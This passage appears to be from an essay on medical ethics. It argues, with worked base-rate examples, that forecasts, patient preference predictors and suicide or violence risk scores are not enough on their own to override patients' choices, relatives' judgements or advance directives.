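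He could well be mistaken. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate how badly, and for how long, a misfortune will affect them. Riis and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people record their mood several times a day for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. But Lucas (2007) used surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that those who became disabled were lastingly less satisfied with their lives. How well people adapt probably depends on the condition and on how researchers measure wellbeing.

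Preferences can change too. Prince and colleagues cite a review of what patients want at the end of life, in which most people's preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

A serious argument supports doing more than telling the man about the forecast. His refusal depends on a prediction, the program predicts better than he does, and soft paternalism permits intervention when people lack information. If someone were about to drink poison because he thought it was water, we would knock the bottle out of his hand.

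But the man with the bottle would stop as soon as we told him what was in it, whereas the man with failing kidneys has heard the forecast and still refuses dialysis. The forecast may not even apply to him, because the program learned from people who agreed to dialysis and stayed on it. People who expected to hate it were more likely to refuse, and those who did hate it were more likely to stop, so the program has little data on people like him.

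The program may also be predicting the wrong thing. He says he would be miserable, but perhaps he really cares about not depending on a machine, and a good mood next year would not give him that. Even if he would later be glad of the treatment, that isn't enough to justify forcing it on him. If a drug made people content with whatever happened to them, everyone who received it would approve afterwards, but it would still be wrong to inject them against their will.

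Finally, the 80% forecast is for people who have dialysis voluntarily. Forced dialysis would mean restraining him for hours, several times a week, for the rest of his life.

So with a better forecast, the doctor may inform the man, tell him frankly that she thinks he is making a mistake, and introduce him to people on dialysis. She could also suggest that he try it for a month and promise to stop whenever he asks. That would replace a prediction based on other people with his own experience, which seems the best response to this kind of error. She should explain where the 80% comes from, but not keep repeating it until he gives in. To treat him against his will, she has to prove that he cannot decide, and no forecast of his happiness can prove that.

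### Patients who cannot decide

An unconscious patient has no current judgement for a prediction to override. Someone else, often a relative, usually has to apply a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen if able to decide and the moral claim that others should choose the same. A prediction can help only with the factual question.

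Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) pooled studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other surrogates tried to guess the answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) treats as roughly the upper limit of what relatives achieve. Accuracy seems to fall close to chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, which is when the patient's preference matters most. Prince and colleagues call surrogates no more reliable than chance, but that is too harsh as a summary of the average.

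In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model could then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose.

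*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Earp and colleagues, proposed a language model further trained on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics and say they have not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype.

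Other researchers have built something similar, including Starke and Jox, who had criticised the proposal. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions of the model, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners. That is promising, but if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, for example, the best version would be only 5.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "yes".

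Tests of language models have had mixed results. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that models such as GPT-4 can predict average choices about 70% of the time, but that it was unclear whether they could predict how individuals differ. One test, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that an early personalised prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This is much stronger evidence that the system can predict preferences if the participants answered before seeing its answer.

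The experiment on moral choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is more informative about personalisation. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to choose. The 20 examples evidently contained enough information to predict a person's choices fairly well, but the language models failed to use it.

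All these tests used people who could say what they wanted, or data derived from such people. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can fully check a prediction about a real incapacitated patient, because the patient cannot answer now, may die without answering, and may have changed by the time he recovers. They add that relatives' guesses have the same problem, and they seem right that we should compare the available methods instead of demanding certainty.

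But the numbers so far do not justify letting a predictor override a relative. Suppose a relative is right 68% of the time and a predictor 71% of the time, the question has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. For 100 patients we would expect:

| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 48 | 23 |
| Predictor wrong | 20 | 9 |

When the two agree, they are right about 48 of 57 patients (84%), which could reassure a daughter deciding whether doctors should switch off a ventilator. When they disagree, the predictor is right about 23 of 43 patients (53%), only slightly better than chance.

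### Whether a correct guess respects a person's reasons

Some critics would object even to a much more accurate predictor. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares relying on such a predictor to a puzzle about courts. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. The statistics seem more than strong enough for Jane to win a civil case against the first company, yet most American courts would not let her win on statistics alone, without some evidence about this particular bus.

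Sharadin then imagines a hospital policy that nobody has proposed. You have written a detailed advance directive refusing palliative care in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise, the hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your demographic characteristics prefer it and the ethics board concludes that you must have been wrong about yourself. You seem to have a complaint, but it is hard to say what the complaint is if the hospital's prediction is more likely than your directive to match what you want.

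One answer is that the 99.94% figure does not account for the directive. Of 10,000 people with your characteristics, 9,994 want the care and six do not. Suppose all six refuse it in writing, and one in 1,000 of the others, about ten people, do so by mistake. Then six of the sixteen refusals are genuine (38%). If such mistakes happen only once in 10,000, six of the seven refusals are genuine (86%). The hospital cannot tell from its figure which of these is closer to the truth.

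But this answer does not cover every case, because 38% is less than half. A better answer is that a directive is a decision as well as evidence. Officials do not change a ballot even if a pollster is 99.94% sure the voter meant to tick the other box. They count the vote because the voter had the authority to cast it, and a patient's directive should count for the same reason.

That argument supports advance directives, but most patients have not written one. Sharadin considers whether predicting these patients' preferences from statistics assaults their autonomy by treating the preferences as if age or sex had fixed them, and leans towards thinking it does not. If you bring your host wine because people who listen to her favourite radio station tend to prefer wine to ale, you are trying to bring something she will enjoy, and you need not believe that the station made her like wine.

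The philosopher Stephen John also worries that relying on a fact a patient would reject as a reason fails to respect her. For example, a predictor would use both the age and the religion of an elderly, observant Catholic. She might see her religion as a reason to choose a treatment and her age as irrelevant, while another woman might think the opposite.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that a predictor uses such facts as evidence, not as reasons. Being born in the American Midwest is not a reason to refuse a breathing tube, but it is evidence that a patient would refuse one if people born there refuse more often. They imagine an unconscious woman who did not want anyone to consider her birthplace. The predictor has a 75% chance of choosing the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55% chance if it does not. They think using it better respects her autonomy, because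 autonomy concerns what happens in her life and not how someone else reached the decision. Her wish about the method still carries some weight as a separate consideration.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds their defence convincing against earlier objections but raises another. People have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a man may crave a drink and wish he did not. A model trained only on his choices might predict the craving but miss the wish. Mainz regards the objection as one reason against predictors, though it may not be enough to reject them.

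Jardas and colleagues make a good case that using statistics need not be disrespectful, but it doesn't follow that a predictor tracks the patient's reasons. Suppose a man wanted every possible treatment until he watched his brother spend two months on a ventilator, and now he wants none. His age, religion and education haven't changed, so a demographic predictor would give the same answer as before. That answer might happen to be right, but the predictor would not be tracking his reasons, just as the clot program that judged patients by their ward was not tracking whether they could walk.

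Prediction errors may also fall more heavily on some patients than on others. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, points out that predictions may fail patients whose preferences are atypical for their age or gender, or whose backgrounds are rare in the data. These patients are often the ones who most need someone to listen to their particular reasons. The data can also mislead about whole groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those orders might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation when the data partly reflect well-founded distrust of hospitals.

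A personalised predictor could do better if its data included evidence of the patient's reasons. In an example from Earp and colleagues, the predictor's explanation cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as his friend's father did after a stroke. That would be an excellent reason, but language models can produce plausible explanations that have nothing to do with how they reached their output. The developers should delete the email, or replace it with one expressing the opposite wish, and see whether the prediction changes. If it does not, the email was probably not the basis for it.

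Earp and colleagues doubt that a predictor has to understand a patient's reasons, because knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment helps even if nobody knows why. That is true when his wishes for his current situation are on record. His reasons become more useful in situations he never considered. If he refused ventilation because he feared a long decline, a doctor can infer that he might accept it for two days after an operation.

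### When a preference predictor should decide

Even if a predictor tracked all of a patient's reasons, its output would not be his decision. The German survey distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which means making one's own choices, from autonomy as authenticity, which means getting treatment that fits one's preferences. A predictor, like a relative, can serve only authenticity.

The simplest way to restore some sovereignty is to ask people beforehand. Jardas and colleagues cite a survey about what people would want if a predictor made relatives' guesses more accurate:

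| Preferred use of the predictor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Give the prediction to the family | 54% |
| Follow it unless the family objects | 18% |
| Follow it even if the family objects | 7% |
| Do not use it | 15% |

Following the prediction over a son's objections would carry out the patient's own instruction for the 7%, but would go beyond what everyone else accepted. Earp and colleagues also discuss Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. This is probably the best use of such a system, because the patient can fix any error with a few minutes of editing, and a directive he has checked and signed has an authority that no prediction has.

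Without such an instruction, anyone who wants the prediction to prevail should have to justify it. High accuracy alone never seems enough to set aside a clear directive that fits the situation. To override a relative, a hospital would need evidence that the predictor is much better than relatives for patients like this one, and that the relative has no specific information the predictor lacks, such as what the patient said last Christmas.

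The burden is lighter for patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them, because the alternative is a guess by a doctor who has never met them. But Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that someone still has to choose which facts go into the model and how to weight them, and that several reasonable models may result. If their predictions for a patient differ, the hospital should say so instead of picking one. The designers also have to choose what to predict. A BMJ blog post describes a team that set out to build a resuscitation predictor and had to ask whether it should predict the order a patient actually had or the one the patient would have wanted. A model trained on actual orders would reproduce doctors' past mistakes.

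Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the concern that families and doctors might become morally or even legally bound to follow a very accurate predictor. That would be a mistake even if the predictions were perfect. A patient might have refused a treatment only because he expected pain that doctors can now prevent, and someone has to be free to take this into account.

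### When capacity or safety is in dispute

Psychiatrists sometimes treat people who clearly refuse treatment. In many countries the law allows this if a mental disorder makes someone a danger to themselves or others, and in some places it allows this even if the person is capable of deciding. Risk scores could influence decisions about such treatment.

In *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) imagine a patient who has let an app scan his social media for signs of suicidal thoughts. After a day of watching bad news, he shares an article and jokes that he is off to jump from the balcony. The app alerts his psychiatrist. The patient tells her that he is not suicidal, but she feels obliged to act on the alert and applies for a compulsory assessment in hospital.

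Whether she is right depends partly on how common suicide is among the people the app monitors. Chung and colleagues (2017) found about 484 suicides per 100,000 people per year after discharge from psychiatric hospitals, or roughly one in 200. Suppose a score identifies 80% of those who will die by suicide within a year and wrongly flags 10% of the others. For 10,000 recently discharged patients:

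| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 1,035 flags are correct, or about 4%. If the score wrongly flagged 1% instead of 10%, there would still be about 100 wrong flags for 40 correct ones. In the general population, at the American rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people per year, the original score would flag about 100,000 of every million people. About 112 of those flagged, or about 0.1%, would die by suicide.

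Real models have the same problem. Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Many classified people well overall, but for most models that predicted deaths, at most 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

In the earlier section on predictions, treatment was worthwhile if *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*). At a probability of 4%, the benefit of acting on a correct flag must be about 25 times the harm of acting on a wrong one. A friendly phone call easily meets this standard. Detention might meet it if it saved everyone who would otherwise have died, since a life might be worth 25 short stays in hospital. But if it saved one in ten, the hospital would have to detain all 1,035 people to save four, or about 260 people for each life. Detention can also do harm that the calculation leaves out, such as teaching patients not to tell psychiatrists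 what they are thinking.

Violence risk scores can look better because researchers often test them where violence is common. In a review by Fazel and colleagues (2012), about 41% of the people rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence, so most did not. Protecting other people is not paternalism, so a patient's ability to decide for himself does not by itself rule out overriding his judgement. But the state does not normally lock up a sober, mentally healthy man with a history of bar fights because a score gives him a 41% chance of another. It is hard to see why a psychiatric diagnosis alone should make the same probability enough to detain someone.

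Whoever seeks detention should therefore have to prove the case with evidence about this patient. A clinician should have examined him in person, found either that he cannot make the decision or that he poses a serious and immediate danger, and considered less drastic help. The detention should be short, and he should be able to challenge it promptly before an independent tribunal that can see what produced the score. The score is a good reason to call him and ask how he is. In the balcony joke case, the psychiatrist has already asked, and unless she noticed something else that worried her, the alert gives her little reason to disbelieve him.

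A low score can also prevail over a patient's judgement. McCradden and colleagues imagine someone who comes to a psychiatric emergency department and asks for help with suicidal thoughts. A model predicts a low risk, partly because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, so the staff dismiss what the patient told them and send the patient back to outpatient care. In the table above, the score did not flag ten of the 50 people who die by suicide, so staff should never turn away someone who asks for help because of a low score.
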